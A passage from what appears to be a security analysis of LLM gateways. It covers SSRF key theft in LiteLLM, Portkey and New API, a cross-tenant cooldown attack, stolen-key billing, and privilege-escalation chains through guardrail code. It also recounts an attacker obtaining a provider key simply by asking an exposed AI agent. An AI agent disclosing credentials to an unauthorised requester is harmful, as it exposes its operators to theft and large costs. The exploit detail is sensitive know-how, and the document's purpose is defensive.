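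Of these requests, 2,704 went to the connection test for models. They directed the gateway to a server the attacker controlled and gave a reference to the gateway's own master key as the credential. A vulnerable gateway would look up the reference and send the real key to the attacker. In the 2024 flaw, the gateway sent only the provider key it would have used anyway, but here the attacker could choose which secret to take from the gateway's environment, where operators often keep several.

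Another 16 requests used the ordinary chat endpoint, as in CVE-2024-6587. Fourteen pointed to the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can get short-lived credentials for its own account, and two pointed to the sender's own server. The remaining request was an attempt to save a model with a new address in the gateway's configuration. That address pointed back to the gateway's own machine, so the request was probably a test.

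The total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. All 2,704 connection-test requests were labelled as coming from the same desktop browser. Each sending address was active on a single day, and most sent exactly 159 requests. Zenity Labs infer from this pattern that one automated tool was working from rotating cloud addresses. The tool used two collection servers, so only one or two groups may have been behind more than 99% of the traffic.

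A honeypot records attempts, so the figures also don't measure how many real gateways lost keys. To test whether the attempts would have worked, Zenity Labs replayed a captured request against a real copy of LiteLLM 1.74.0. The gateway sent its master key to the lab's test server and reported to the caller that the connection had succeeded. Zenity Labs also reproduced the theft on versions 1.81.0 and 1.82.0.

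However, the captured requests would succeed only on a badly configured gateway. LiteLLM requires the master key for the connection test. The attackers didn't have a victim's key, so they sent the example key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. That key works if the operator copied it into a live system or never set a master key, in which case the gateway accepts any key.

The master key is an odd target in both situations, because the attacker either already knows it or there is none. The campaign may have served mainly to find vulnerable gateways. Each request carried a label with the target's address, so the attackers could see which gateways had responded. They could then have returned and used the same method to steal the provider keys.

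The 2024 patch for CVE-2024-6587 did not prevent this because it checked for the address only at the top level of a request, where chat requests carry it. The connection test expects a model's settings in a nested group, so even a legitimate test puts the address one level down. An operator who had installed the patch could reasonably believe that callers could no longer choose the address, even though the connection test still accepted one.

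Version 1.83.14, released on 27 April 2026, rejected the request when Zenity Labs tried it, because references to environment variables are no longer allowed in such requests. This closed the route to the master key but did not resolve who may choose the address. The code behind the connection test is among the five files that LiteLLM had to correct for CVE-2026-84377, which affects version 1.83.14.

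### Portkey and New API

LiteLLM and another gateway with separate code have much the same flaws, so careless coding alone may not explain them.

Versions of Portkey's open-source gateway before 1.14.0 let a caller name the destination in a header, a labelled line sent with a web request. This header took priority over the gateway's other ways of choosing an address. According to Portkey's advisory for the flaw (CVE-2025-66405), reproduced in CVELogic's *Portkey.ai Gateway* (2025), an attacker could make the gateway contact any host on the internal network, including the cloud metadata service. Version 1.14.0 added a list of permitted destinations and blocked private networks, metadata services and the gateway's own machine.

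The severity ratings for this flaw are little help in judging its urgency because they disagree. *CVE-2025-66405* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 6.9 (medium) under version 4 of the standard scoring system and 9.8 (critical) under version 3.

The new protection didn't cover every route into the gateway. In August 2026 the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-82270. VulnCheck's *Portkey AI Gateway Server-Side Request Forgery via /v1/proxy/* explains that one group of routes never ran the code that validates requests, so an attacker could use the same header there to reach internal services and steal provider keys. LiteLLM's flaw was different because its check missed fields in unexpected places.

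VulnCheck lists versions up to and including 1.15.2 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-82270* (2026) lists 1.15.2 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. HOL Guard had no report of a fix as of 13 October. Operators should therefore treat 1.15.2 as vulnerable.

Like LiteLLM, New API can fetch an image or file from a link in the caller's request. Before version 0.9.0.5, it did not properly check where the link led. NVD's *CVE-2025-59146* notes that user registration is often on by default, so an outsider could sign up as a tenant. The fix gave administrators detailed control over the server's outgoing requests.

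Someone then found a way around it with a redirect, a web server's instruction to fetch a different address. OSV's *GHSA-9f46-w24h-69w4* (2025) explains that New API applied its restrictions only to the first address, so a permitted outside server could redirect the gateway to an internal one. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-47975* (2025) reports that this second flaw, CVE-2025-62155, affects versions before 0.9.6, which contains the fix.

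In May 2026, the threat-intelligence feed CraftedSignal (2026) reported a second bypass, which affected versions up to 0.11.9-alpha.1. The filter blocked the usual internal addresses but missed one that Linux treats as the machine itself. Both bypasses required only an ordinary user's key.

Unlike the descriptions of the LiteLLM flaws, these don't mention a provider key leaving the gateway. But the patches failed in a similar way. Each blocked the reported request, but a slightly different one still worked.

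### What each remedy would have stopped

The table shows how well four remedies would work against the attacks, based on the published descriptions rather than experiments. This assumes that the gateway applies each remedy on every route.

| Attack | Allowlist of destinations | Each key bound to its host | Check on every redirect | Limits on outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider key sent to an outside server (LiteLLM, CVE-2024-6587 and CVE-2026-84377) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if only approved hosts are reachable |
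| Master key sent through the connection test (LiteLLM) | Yes | Only if the binding covers every secret | No | Yes, if only approved hosts are reachable |
| Model request sent to an internal service (LiteLLM and Portkey) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Download redirected to an internal service (New API, CVE-2025-62155) | Yes, but most ordinary images fail too | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download from the gateway's own machine (New API, May 2026) | Yes, but most ordinary images fail too | No | No | Only with a firewall on that machine |

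An allowlist works well for model calls because an organisation uses a limited number of providers. It is safer than a list of forbidden addresses because it also blocks addresses that nobody anticipated. However, teams that want to try a new provider or use their own endpoint must ask an administrator, and organisations that run models on their own cluster need exceptions for those internal servers. Each entry should be as narrow as possible, because if the list permits a cloud company's whole domain, an attacker may be able to rent a server under it.

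An allowlist is hardly practical for downloads, because users send links to images from all over the web. A gateway could instead require the client to put the image itself in the request, which makes requests larger. It could also move downloads to a separate machine. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59146* (2025) lists New API's separate image-processing worker as a temporary protection for people who couldn't upgrade. Such a worker helps only if it holds no secrets and can't reach the internal network.

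Binding keys to hosts addresses the theft of provider keys more directly. The gateway stores each key with the host it belongs to and compares that host with the actual destination just before it sends the request. If they differ, it leaves the key out. Under LiteLLM's rule for CVE-2026-84377, the gateway instead attached the key unless it noticed an override. With binding, even if an override passes every earlier check, the hosts won't match and the attacker will receive a request without the key.

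Binding each stored key to approved addresses adds little work for legitimate users. A provider with several regional addresses needs several entries, and an administrator who wants to test a stored key at a new address has to approve that address first. Binding doesn't stop the request itself, so an attacker could still probe internal services. Binding also has to cover the master key and any other secret the gateway can look up. The master key belongs to no provider, so the gateway should never send it anywhere.

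Checking redirects is a narrower remedy, but any gateway that downloads files needs it. The gateway has to apply the same rules to each new address as to the first. It should also check the IP address it is about to connect to, because a harmless-looking domain name can resolve to an internal machine. Refusing all redirects is simpler, but it would break many ordinary image links. It would rarely affect model calls, since a provider's address seldom redirects.

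Limits on outbound traffic are the only remedy here that doesn't depend on the gateway's own code. A firewall checks the connection the gateway tries to make, however the caller wrote the address. It would have limited exploitation of CVE-2026-84377 before anyone knew about the flaw. It also still applies if an attacker hijacks an administrator account and adds a pass-through route or changes a deployment's address, but the same attacker could edit an allowlist kept in the gateway's settings.

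A firewall that blocks only internal addresses would protect the metadata service but let a provider key go to an outside server. The sample rules in SentinelOne's entry permit two providers and reject other connections on the standard HTTPS port, but on their own they leave every other port open. At least one of the collection servers in Zenity's record used a different port, so those rules would not have stopped it. An operator should block all outbound connections by default and permit only those the gateway needs.

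A firewall elsewhere on the network also can't inspect a request that the gateway sends to its own machine, as in New API's third flaw. Some gateways need the metadata service because it supplies the credentials they use to call models on the same cloud. Blocking it would break those calls, so the operator has to supply the credentials another way or limit what the machine's cloud account can do.

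A gateway still needs a strong master key alongside these measures. With one, it would have refused all 2,704 connection-test requests that Zenity recorded, without affecting legitimate users.

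## Shared quotas that let one tenant cut off another

Tenants on a gateway usually have separate quotas but share deployments. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) shows that one LiteLLM tenant can exploit this to make working models unavailable to another. The attacker needs only an ordinary virtual key and harmless prompts. The attack can cause an outage or send the victim's requests to the wrong region, but it doesn't expose keys or data.

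### How a gateway enforces a quota

LiteLLM can limit requests per minute, tokens per minute, simultaneous requests and dollars spent by a key, team or user. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway by default reserves an estimated cost before the call, so requests in progress count against the budget.

The estimate is the most the request could cost, given its contents, the model's price and the maximum response length. Suppose a key has $1 left and each request could cost up to 40 cents. Two simultaneous requests reserve 80 cents, so the gateway refuses a third, even if each would have cost only 5 cents. After each response, LiteLLM replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

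Token limits work in a similar way. If the client doesn't set a maximum response length, LiteLLM reserves a fixed number of output tokens. The gateway admits too many simultaneous requests if this estimate is too low, which lets the tenant exceed the limit, and refuses requests that would have fitted if it is too high. Operators can set a more realistic estimate for each key or team.

A busy gateway often runs as several copies, which need to share their usage counters. LiteLLM keeps these counters in Redis, an in-memory database. If Redis goes down, each copy counts separately, so a key limited to two requests a minute could make 20 on a gateway with ten copies. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, a key may be able to exceed its budget until LiteLLM corrects the counter.

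LiteLLM has two settings that make it refuse requests when it can't verify these counters. Both are off by default, presumably because most operators would rather exceed a limit briefly than stop every application. The problem is worse on a gateway with no main database, where LiteLLM logs one warning at startup, then ignores the overall budget and keeps serving requests.

The Portkey gateway can check limits at five levels before a request reaches the provider. Bifrost's *Budget and Limits* explains that the gateway keeps budgets and usage in each copy's memory, so its open-source version doesn't support several copies sharing a database.

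### Provider quotas cover everyone behind the gateway

A provider's own limits usually apply to the customer's whole account. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits each organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. It may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can exceed it. The provider then returns a 429 error, the standard web code for too many requests, often with the number of seconds to wait.

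Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces and give each one a lower limit than the account's. In its example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. If a gateway uses one provider key for all its tenants, workspace limits don't stop one tenant from using up the others' quota, because all their traffic counts towards the same workspace.

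The gateway's own limits may not protect tenants from each other either. Tenants rarely all need their full allowance at once, so an operator may let the allowances add up to more than the provider permits. This uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle, which is one reason to share a gateway, but it also means that one tenant can use up the shared quota while staying within its own allowance.

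### Why LiteLLM shares cooldowns

When a deployment fails, LiteLLM puts it in cooldown for every tenant. This is sensible if the provider's server has crashed, because the other tenants' requests would also fail.

A 429 error may reflect a limit that applies to only one tenant, or a shortage that ends within a second or two. But in LiteLLM version 1.99.0, which Gao and colleagues tested, a single 429 can start a cooldown if the model group contains another deployment.

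LiteLLM's *Router* documentation lists a default cooldown of 60 seconds, but Gao and colleagues report 5 seconds for version 1.99.0. The documentation may describe an older version, so operators should set the duration themselves. A duration set for a particular deployment takes priority. Otherwise LiteLLM uses the waiting time given in the provider's error, or the general default if the error doesn't give one.

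### A refused request that puts a working deployment in cooldown

In the first attack, the gateway refuses the attacker's request and never contacts a provider, but still puts a deployment in cooldown.

The attacker first uses up their own requests-per-minute limit on an unrelated model. They then send another request with the identifier of a deployment that the victim uses. LiteLLM correctly refuses this request with a 429 error. But the code that handles failures receives the identifier along with the error and treats the refusal as a failure of that deployment. The next time the victim sends a request, LiteLLM avoids the deployment even though it is working.

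Gao and colleagues tested this on a gateway with two primary deployments and a 20-second cooldown. The attacker was limited to one request a minute and used that up with a single permitted request. The attacker then sent two more requests, each with the identifier of a different primary deployment, and the gateway moved the victim to a fallback. When the identifiers were missing or unknown, the victim stayed on a primary deployment. The gateway refused all of these over-limit requests without calling a provider.

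The attacker must know the right identifiers, which Gao and colleagues supplied. LiteLLM's responses can reveal the identifier of the deployment that handled the request, so a tenant who shares that deployment might learn it through ordinary use. The researchers did not measure how hard it would be to learn the identifiers this way. Removing the identifier from responses would make it harder to learn but would not stop an attacker who already has it.

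### A cooldown that outlasts the shortage

The second attack uses only requests that the gateway permits, and the attacker doesn't need to know any identifiers. The attacker sends enough traffic to exhaust the deployments' limits, which causes 429 errors and puts the deployments in cooldown. They stay in cooldown even after the limits clear, which happens soon.

For one deployment, let t_clear be the time when its limit clears and t_expire the time when its cooldown ends. If t_clear comes first, LiteLLM wrongly excludes the deployment during the interval

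[t_clear, t_expire)

which lasts t_expire − t_clear seconds. Suppose a deployment refuses a request at time 0 and LiteLLM starts a 15-second cooldown. If the limit clears at 2 seconds, the deployment could serve the victim from then on, but LiteLLM excludes it until 15 seconds, so the victim loses 13 seconds of service. With a 5-second cooldown, the loss would be 3 seconds. If the limit took 20 seconds to clear, there would be no wrongful exclusion, because the deployment would have refused the victim's requests anyway.

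The victim notices this only if every suitable deployment is in cooldown at the same time. If even one remains, LiteLLM can use it.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on a gateway that allowed each of two tenants 15 requests a minute. Two primary deployments, labelled "US", each accepted six requests a minute, for a combined limit of 12. The attacker sent 14 requests, and the gateway admitted them all because they were within the attacker's allowance. Nine went to the US deployments and five to a fallback labelled "EU". The victim had been using the US deployments, but its next request went to the EU fallback, even though it had used little of its own allowance.

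The researchers then varied the number of requests in the attack. They used two mock servers, which imitate a provider's limits and errors and together accepted 16 requests in a two-second window. Bursts of up to 16 requests never diverted the victim in ten trials, while bursts of 20 or more always did. With two to eight servers, a burst four requests below the combined capacity never put the whole pool in cooldown, and a burst 12 above it always did. A larger pool therefore takes more requests to attack, and an admission limit well below the pool's capacity would stop a single tenant from carrying out the attack.

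To check whether the servers still had capacity when the gateway refused the victim, the researchers sent requests directly to the servers as well as through the gateway. With a 15-second cooldown and no fallback, LiteLLM rejected the victim's requests at 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the attack, while the direct requests succeeded. It accepted the victim's requests again at 17 seconds. With cooldowns off, the victim's requests succeeded from 3 seconds onwards, so the cooldown had caused the rejections. The researchers saw the same pattern with a real model running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

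An attacker can also renew the cooldown by sending more bursts. The researchers ran two 90-second tests, with a burst every 13 seconds in the first and every 25 seconds in the second. LiteLLM refused 137 of the victim's 212 requests in the first test and 148 of 219 in the second, or about two-thirds in each, although the attacker was active only about 4% and 1.5% of the time. Neither test had a per-key quota, and the victim's requests all fell between bursts. The tests show that brief bursts can cause long outages, but not how long a tenant with an enforced limit could sustain them.

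### Wrong regions and changed votes

With fallback on, the victim may never see an error, which can be worse than an outage for an organisation that must keep its data in one region. Gao and colleagues ran 20 trials in which the attack disabled every deployment in the permitted region. All 20 requests broke the victim's policy when fallback to another region was on, whereas LiteLLM refused all 20 when fallback was off. An operator with such a rule should allow fallback only to permitted regions and include at least one fallback deployment that the same burst is unlikely to disable.

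The researchers also tried the first attack on an application that asks five models the same question and takes the most common answer. The attacker controlled one model, which always gave the same answer, and used refused requests to put the other four models' deployments in cooldown. This changed the application's answer on all eight questions where it had originally differed from the attacker's, including five that the application had answered correctly. Requiring at least three valid votes prevented the attacker's model from deciding the answer alone, but the attack still stopped the application from answering any of the nine questions tested.

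### Two fixes and what they cost

Gao and colleagues built a fix for each attack. For the first attack, the gateway marks errors caused by a key's own limit, and the code that starts cooldowns ignores marked errors. A client can't forge the mark because it exists only inside the gateway's process. In a test with one worker process, the fix kept the victim on its primary deployment, while real deployment errors still caused a fallback.

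To defend against the second attack, the gateway keeps a separate 429 cooldown for each tenant, which the researchers call tenant scoping. An attacker who triggers a 429 has to wait, but the victim can still try the deployment. Other errors, such as a server crash, still start a cooldown for everyone.

The main test of tenant scoping used four worker processes, enforced quotas and mock servers. In each of five runs, the attacker triggered cooldowns, and the victim sent 12 requests after the primary deployments had recovered. Standard LiteLLM still sent 54 of the 60 requests to a fallback. With tenant scoping, all 60 went to the primary deployments.

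Tenant scoping wastes more requests during a real shortage, because each tenant has to discover the shortage separately. In another test, 64 tenants sent four requests each to deployments that refused everything. Standard LiteLLM passed on a median of 15 of the 256 requests, while the version with tenant scoping passed on 209. But once the deployments recovered, tenant scoping let through all 40 test requests, while the standard version let through none.

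The fix's other overheads seem modest. With 16 tenants, the median response time rose from about 19 to 25 milliseconds, though it hardly changed with one tenant or 64. Records for 1,024 tenants and two deployments took up 368 kilobytes. After a simulated server failure with only four tenants, standard LiteLLM served 35 of 40 recovery requests and the modified version only 13. This difference remains unexplained. Tenant scoping shouldn't affect cooldowns for server failures, so someone should find the cause before putting the fix into production.

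Both fixes are prototypes. Gao and colleagues had not reported the flaws to LiteLLM's maintainers when they wrote the paper, but they planned to do so before publication.

In the meantime, operators can shorten the cooldown. A one-second cooldown restored the victim's service in all five runs of a comparison test, but it also released the attacker from the cooldown and doubled the requests sent to overloaded deployments, from 10 to 20. Disabling cooldowns for 429 errors multiplied those requests by six in one test, and by 16 when clients retried each request twice. Giving important tenants separate deployments avoids the problem more completely if those deployments don't draw on the same provider quota, but it gives up much of the benefit of sharing.

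For most organisations, I'd expect accidents to matter more than attacks, but the mechanism is the same.

 A colleague who starts a large job at a busy time could trigger the same cooldowns without knowing it.

### Other configurations and gateways

How far these attacks apply depends on the configuration. Gao and colleagues examined, but did not run, a sample LiteLLM configuration that Amazon Web Services publishes to demonstrate resilience. One model in it is limited to three requests a minute and its fallback to 25, but both use the same deployment identifier. LiteLLM stores cooldowns by identifier, so a cooldown on the first model would also disable its fallback. Operators can avoid this by giving each deployment its own identifier.

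The researchers also tested Kong 3.6, a general-purpose gateway. Its passive health checking, which is off by default, watches ordinary traffic for errors and stops using a server after several failures. With this feature on and the threshold set to three failures, one user's burst of 40 requests made Kong reject another user's requests, even though the servers were answering direct requests normally. When Kong also tested the servers at regular intervals, service returned after about 9 seconds. LiteLLM's cooldowns last until they expire. The researchers did not test Portkey for this problem.

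### Who pays for a stolen key

Quotas also matter when someone steals a key and runs models at the owner's expense, which is known as LLMjacking or token jacking. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, links much of this theft to the resellers known as transfer stations, which need cheap access and can get stolen keys for little or nothing. In some cases the team investigated, attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them.

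The account holder usually gets the bill and, according to Unit 42, has very little chance of recovering the money. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that in February 2026 a team of three developers in Mexico received a bill of more than $82,000 for two days' use of Google's Gemini models. The team normally spent about $180 a month, and said Google had not offered to adjust the bill. According to the identity company Okta, some providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

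METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an unusually detailed account of such a theft (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI silently disabled the login and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and got the provider key by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't lose that money, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free.

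METR could not have set a spending limit on that key at the time. Its staff were also used to heavy usage and spurious errors, and not all of them could see on the dashboard when the provider was refusing requests for exceeding a rate limit. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible. An alert is most useful for a team with steady usage, like the one in Mexico, where spending rose to hundreds of times the normal level. A useful threshold is harder to set for an organisation whose legitimate usage varies widely.

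### What a budget cap can limit

A cap on a virtual key works well if that is the key someone steals. LiteLLM's documentation gives the example of a key limited to $10 a day and $100 a month. A thief with that key could spend little more than $200 in three weeks, even if the theft spanned two calendar months. An organisation that runs large evaluations would need much higher limits, so it could lose more.

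If the thief has the provider key instead, only a limit at the provider helps. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on its three standard tiers and lets customers set a lower limit. Customers on custom terms have no automatic monthly cap.

When an Anthropic customer reaches its tier's monthly spending cap, the API stops serving the whole organisation until the start of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit. A thief who reaches the cap on the third of the month could cut off every tenant for weeks. A separate spending limit on the gateway's workspace would at least protect the organisation's other workspaces, but Anthropic doesn't allow such limits on the default workspace.

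Budget checks also miss some kinds of use. LiteLLM can't price a batch job when a user submits it, because the request refers to a file of prompts instead of containing them, so it records the cost only when the job finishes. It also skips budget checks for models that the operator has priced at zero, such as those on the organisation's own servers. Those models need rate limits, because a tenant can still overload them.

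Finally, a cap offers little protection if an attacker controls an account that can change it. Unit 42 describes attackers who use stolen developer accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. It recommends short-lived credentials, a review of every account that can change a spending limit, and an AI gateway. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells gateways, but the advice to keep provider keys off developers' machines is sound and would have helped in METR's case.

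### Flaws that let users raise their own limits

Attackers can sometimes change a quota without stealing an administrator's account. The New API gateway had a flaw in its payment handling that allowed this. When a customer pays through Stripe, Stripe sends the gateway a signed message, and the gateway adds credit to the customer's account. The signature depends on a secret that the operator and Stripe share.

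In New API, that secret was empty by default, and the gateway accepted messages anyway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41432* (2026) explains that anyone could sign a forged payment message and give their account as much quota as they wanted. The operator would then pay the providers for usage that nobody had bought. GitLab calls the flaw critical, while OSV's *CVE-2026-41432* rates it high, at 7.1 out of 10. Version 0.12.10 fixes it.

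Before version 1.82.4, LiteLLM had a more direct flaw in its key-management functions, which did not properly check whether the caller was an administrator or owned the key. According to Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.82.4)* (2026), an ordinary internal user could change the maximum budget. The advisory came out on 1 April 2026 without a CVE number, so an operator who tracks only CVEs could have missed it.

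## From an ordinary gateway key to control of the server

Until April 2026, a LiteLLM user with the lowest role could take over the server. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, published on 11 June 2026, explains how three flaws combined to allow this and scores the combination at 9.9 out of 10. The user could issue themselves a virtual key with unchecked permissions, use it to become an administrator, and then make the gateway run code of their choice.

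Someone who can run code on the gateway has every key stored there and the same power over traffic as the operator of a malicious router.

### The three missing checks

LiteLLM checks permissions twice. When a request arrives, the gateway checks whether the caller's role may use the requested function. The function then checks what the caller may change, such as whose record they can edit.

A virtual key can also have its own list of permitted functions, which an administrator might use to restrict a chatbot's key to calling models. But the list could also give a key more access than its user's role allowed, because LiteLLM let a request through if the key's list permitted the function, even when the role did not.

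This matters because, in CVE-2026-47101, ordinary users could write the list as well as administrators. When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked that the key belonged to that user but stored the list without comparing it with the user's role, so users could give themselves a key to every function on the gateway.

Every function that created or changed keys had the same gap, so LiteLLM needed three code changes to close it. The first, on 9 April, stopped ordinary users from setting the list on new or updated keys. The other two followed on 24 April, and version 1.83.14-stable is the first release to include all three.

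The next flaw, CVE-2026-47102, was in the function that lets users update their own records. LiteLLM checked that the record belonged to the caller but not which fields the caller was changing. One field holds the user's role, so users could make themselves administrators of the whole gateway. An administrator of a single organisation could do this directly because that role may call the update function, but an ordinary user needed the over-broad key first. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.10-stable, released on 22 April.

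The last flaw, CVE-2026-40217, concerns guardrails. A guardrail is a hook that inspects prompts or responses and allows, blocks or changes them, for example to remove personal data. LiteLLM lets administrators write a guardrail in Python and submit it to a running gateway. One function tests the code on sample text, and another saves the guardrail for use on real traffic.

The security company X41 D-Sec found the problem in the testing function and described it in *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*. The function searched submitted code for forbidden words before running it. Searching the text can't reliably show what a program will do, and X41 D-Sec got past this check. Obsidian Security found that the saving function didn't search the code at all. In both cases the code could reach all of Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and start other programs.

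LiteLLM fixed the guardrails in two stages. Version 1.82.0-stable added a check inside the guardrail functions that the caller was an administrator. Version 1.83.10-stable replaced the word search with RestrictedPython, a tool that limits which operations Python code may perform.

Before 1.82.0, an attacker could use the over-broad key to reach the guardrail functions directly. From 1.82.0 on, the attacker had to become an administrator first.

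Obsidian Security traces the whole chain to the assumption that an earlier layer had already checked the caller. The function that saved guardrails relied on the gateway's role check, which relied on a list that the caller might have written. An independent check inside each function would have stopped the chain at any step, as the 1.82.0 release did for guardrails.

### Public before the fix

X41 D-Sec reported the guardrail flaw in February and was told to expect a fix by the end of the following week. It published its advisory, including a working demonstration, on 8 April, when the agreed period of secrecy ended. Operators then waited two more weeks for a stable release with the fix.

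Obsidian Security had also reported its findings in February. LiteLLM merged the first guardrail patch within days of the report, but Obsidian waited six weeks for an answer after asking publicly whether its email had arrived.

Attackers used the gap. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the testing function on its decoy gateways between 15 April and 24 May. Of these, 520 arrived on the first day with the same harmless snippet, which showed the sender whether a guessed master key worked and whether the gateway would run submitted code. In May, other addresses sent code that tried to read the gateway's stored secrets or run commands. Zenity Labs replayed two of these attempts on version 1.83.0, and both escaped the restrictions.

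The senders of the 569 requests guessed at the master key, trying 47 different values, mostly defaults and obvious variations. None of the requests used an over-broad virtual key or a changed role. Developers can learn more from Obsidian Security's attack chain, but trying a default key is much less work for most attackers.

### How many gateways had a default key

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's documentation.

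According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 191 of the 294 gateways had no master key and would have accepted anything. The other 103 still had the example key. Before version 1.82.0-stable, LiteLLM gave every caller full administrative rights if the operator had not set a master key.

The 9.6% covers only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. It may understate how many had an easily guessed key, because Wiz tried only one value, while the attackers in Zenity Labs' records tried 47. It could also be too high, since some of the 3,074 could have been honeypots, which often accept default keys on purpose. Wiz repeated the scan in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be honeypots or test systems, so comparing the two scans can't show whether operators have become more careful.

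The example key was still in LiteLLM's setup guide on 9 September, above a comment telling operators to replace it with a long random value. Some operators will miss that comment, so LiteLLM could generate a random key during installation or refuse to start with the example one. Either change would add almost no work for careful operators.

Wiz also showed how an administrator's key leads to control of the server through CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in the function that saves custom guardrails. The flaw appears to be the same one that Obsidian Security found and tracked under CVE-2026-40217. The gateway ran the submitted code as soon as it saved the guardrail, without waiting for a model request. In the official container image, the code ran as root, which has full control of the container.

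LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-59821 in version 1.82.0 in February, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* recommends that version or later. But an operator who upgraded only to 1.82.0 was still exposed. SentinelOne says the patch applied one list of forbidden patterns to both testing and saving custom guardrails. X41 D-Sec had found a way around that kind of filter before 1.82.0 came out. The minimum safe version for custom guardrails was 1.83.10, whose fix is listed under a different CVE number.

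### Attacks that needed no administrator

The other main vulnerability Wiz found, CVE-2026-59822, let an outsider use MCP tools without a valid key. LiteLLM's MCP address accepts either an ordinary LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub. The gateway is supposed to pass an outside token to that service to check. When a credential was not a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as an outside token and opened a session, even if the credential was meaningless text.

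The attacker could then use any MCP server that the operator had opened to all keys. If that server ran database queries, the attacker could run them too. LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases, but an internal knowledge base can contain much that a company wouldn't publish. Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing gateways.

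Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) explains that this bypass reaches only MCP servers and gives no administrative rights, so it does not lead to the guardrail flaw. Its severity depends on what the operator has connected.

Two other flaws from the same period did affect the gateway as a whole. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer) describes one of them, CVE-2026-42208, as an SQL injection, in which text from a request becomes part of a database command. The flaw was in the code that verifies keys, so an attacker could reach it without a valid key. *CVE-2026-42208* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers could read the database and possibly change it. The database holds the virtual keys and the encrypted provider keys.

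CVE-2026-42271 was in the functions that test an MCP server before an administrator saves it. Some MCP servers are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine, and their configuration includes the command to run. According to The Hacker News (2026), the test functions accepted a complete configuration from the caller, so any authenticated user could run commands on the gateway. A tenant on an affected version therefore needed only this flaw to achieve the same result as Obsidian Security's chain of three.

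The table shows when LiteLLM fixed these flaws and when people saw attacks.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Fixed release | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, database access through the key check | Network access | 1.83.7 | Within 36 hours of disclosure, by 29 April |
| CVE-2026-42271, commands through the MCP test | Any virtual key | 1.83.7 | Confirmed when CISA listed it on 8 June |
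| CVE-2026-40217, escape from guardrail restrictions | Administrator access by default | 1.83.10-stable, 22 April | Attempts from 15 April |
| CVE-2026-59822, MCP session without a valid key | Network access | 1.84.0, April | Seen on 7 July; CISA listed it on 2 September |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The deadline for CVE-2026-42271 was 22 June, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*.

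Many companies use CISA's catalogue to decide what to patch first, but it may list a gateway flaw only after attacks have begun. Wiz's decoys recorded exploitation of the MCP bypass eight weeks before CISA listed it. The CVE was published on 8 July, a day after the first recorded attack and about ten weeks after the patch. Operators who installed each stable release promptly already had the fix when that attack came.

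To get all the fixes described here, an operator had to install five LiteLLM releases between February and the end of April (1.82.0, 1.83.7, 1.83.10, 1.83.14 and 1.84.0), or skip straight to the last. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes how its researchers, preparing an attack on LiteLLM for the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, went through four successive chains of flaws as new patches arrived.

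GCVE shows that decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, were still recording attempts to exploit the old flaw CVE-2026-42271 in November. The daily average of attempts over the previous 30 days was less than half the average over 90 days, so interest seems to have been falling.

New flaws have also appeared. On 26 November, the security company VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-136535 as exploited. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) describes it as another case in which an authenticated user can run commands through the settings for a local MCP server. On 6 December, OffSeq published an entry for CVE-2026-145672, a critical flaw that lets someone without a key read files from the gateway. The fixed releases are 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. Version 1.84.0, which was a sufficient upgrade in April, is no longer safe.

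### Configuration that names code

Guardrails and other hooks are risky even when every check works, because LiteLLM loads them by dependency injection. The configuration names a Python object, which the gateway loads at startup and calls at fixed points in each request and response, regardless of what the code does.

Suppose a company wants to remove phone numbers from prompts. A developer writes a Python class that takes a request and returns a cleaned version, then names that class in the configuration. LiteLLM passes each request to the class and continues with whatever the class returns.

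The gateway calls whatever code its configuration names, so anyone who can edit the relevant part of the configuration can run code on the server, even if the permission that allows the edit has a harmless name like "update settings".

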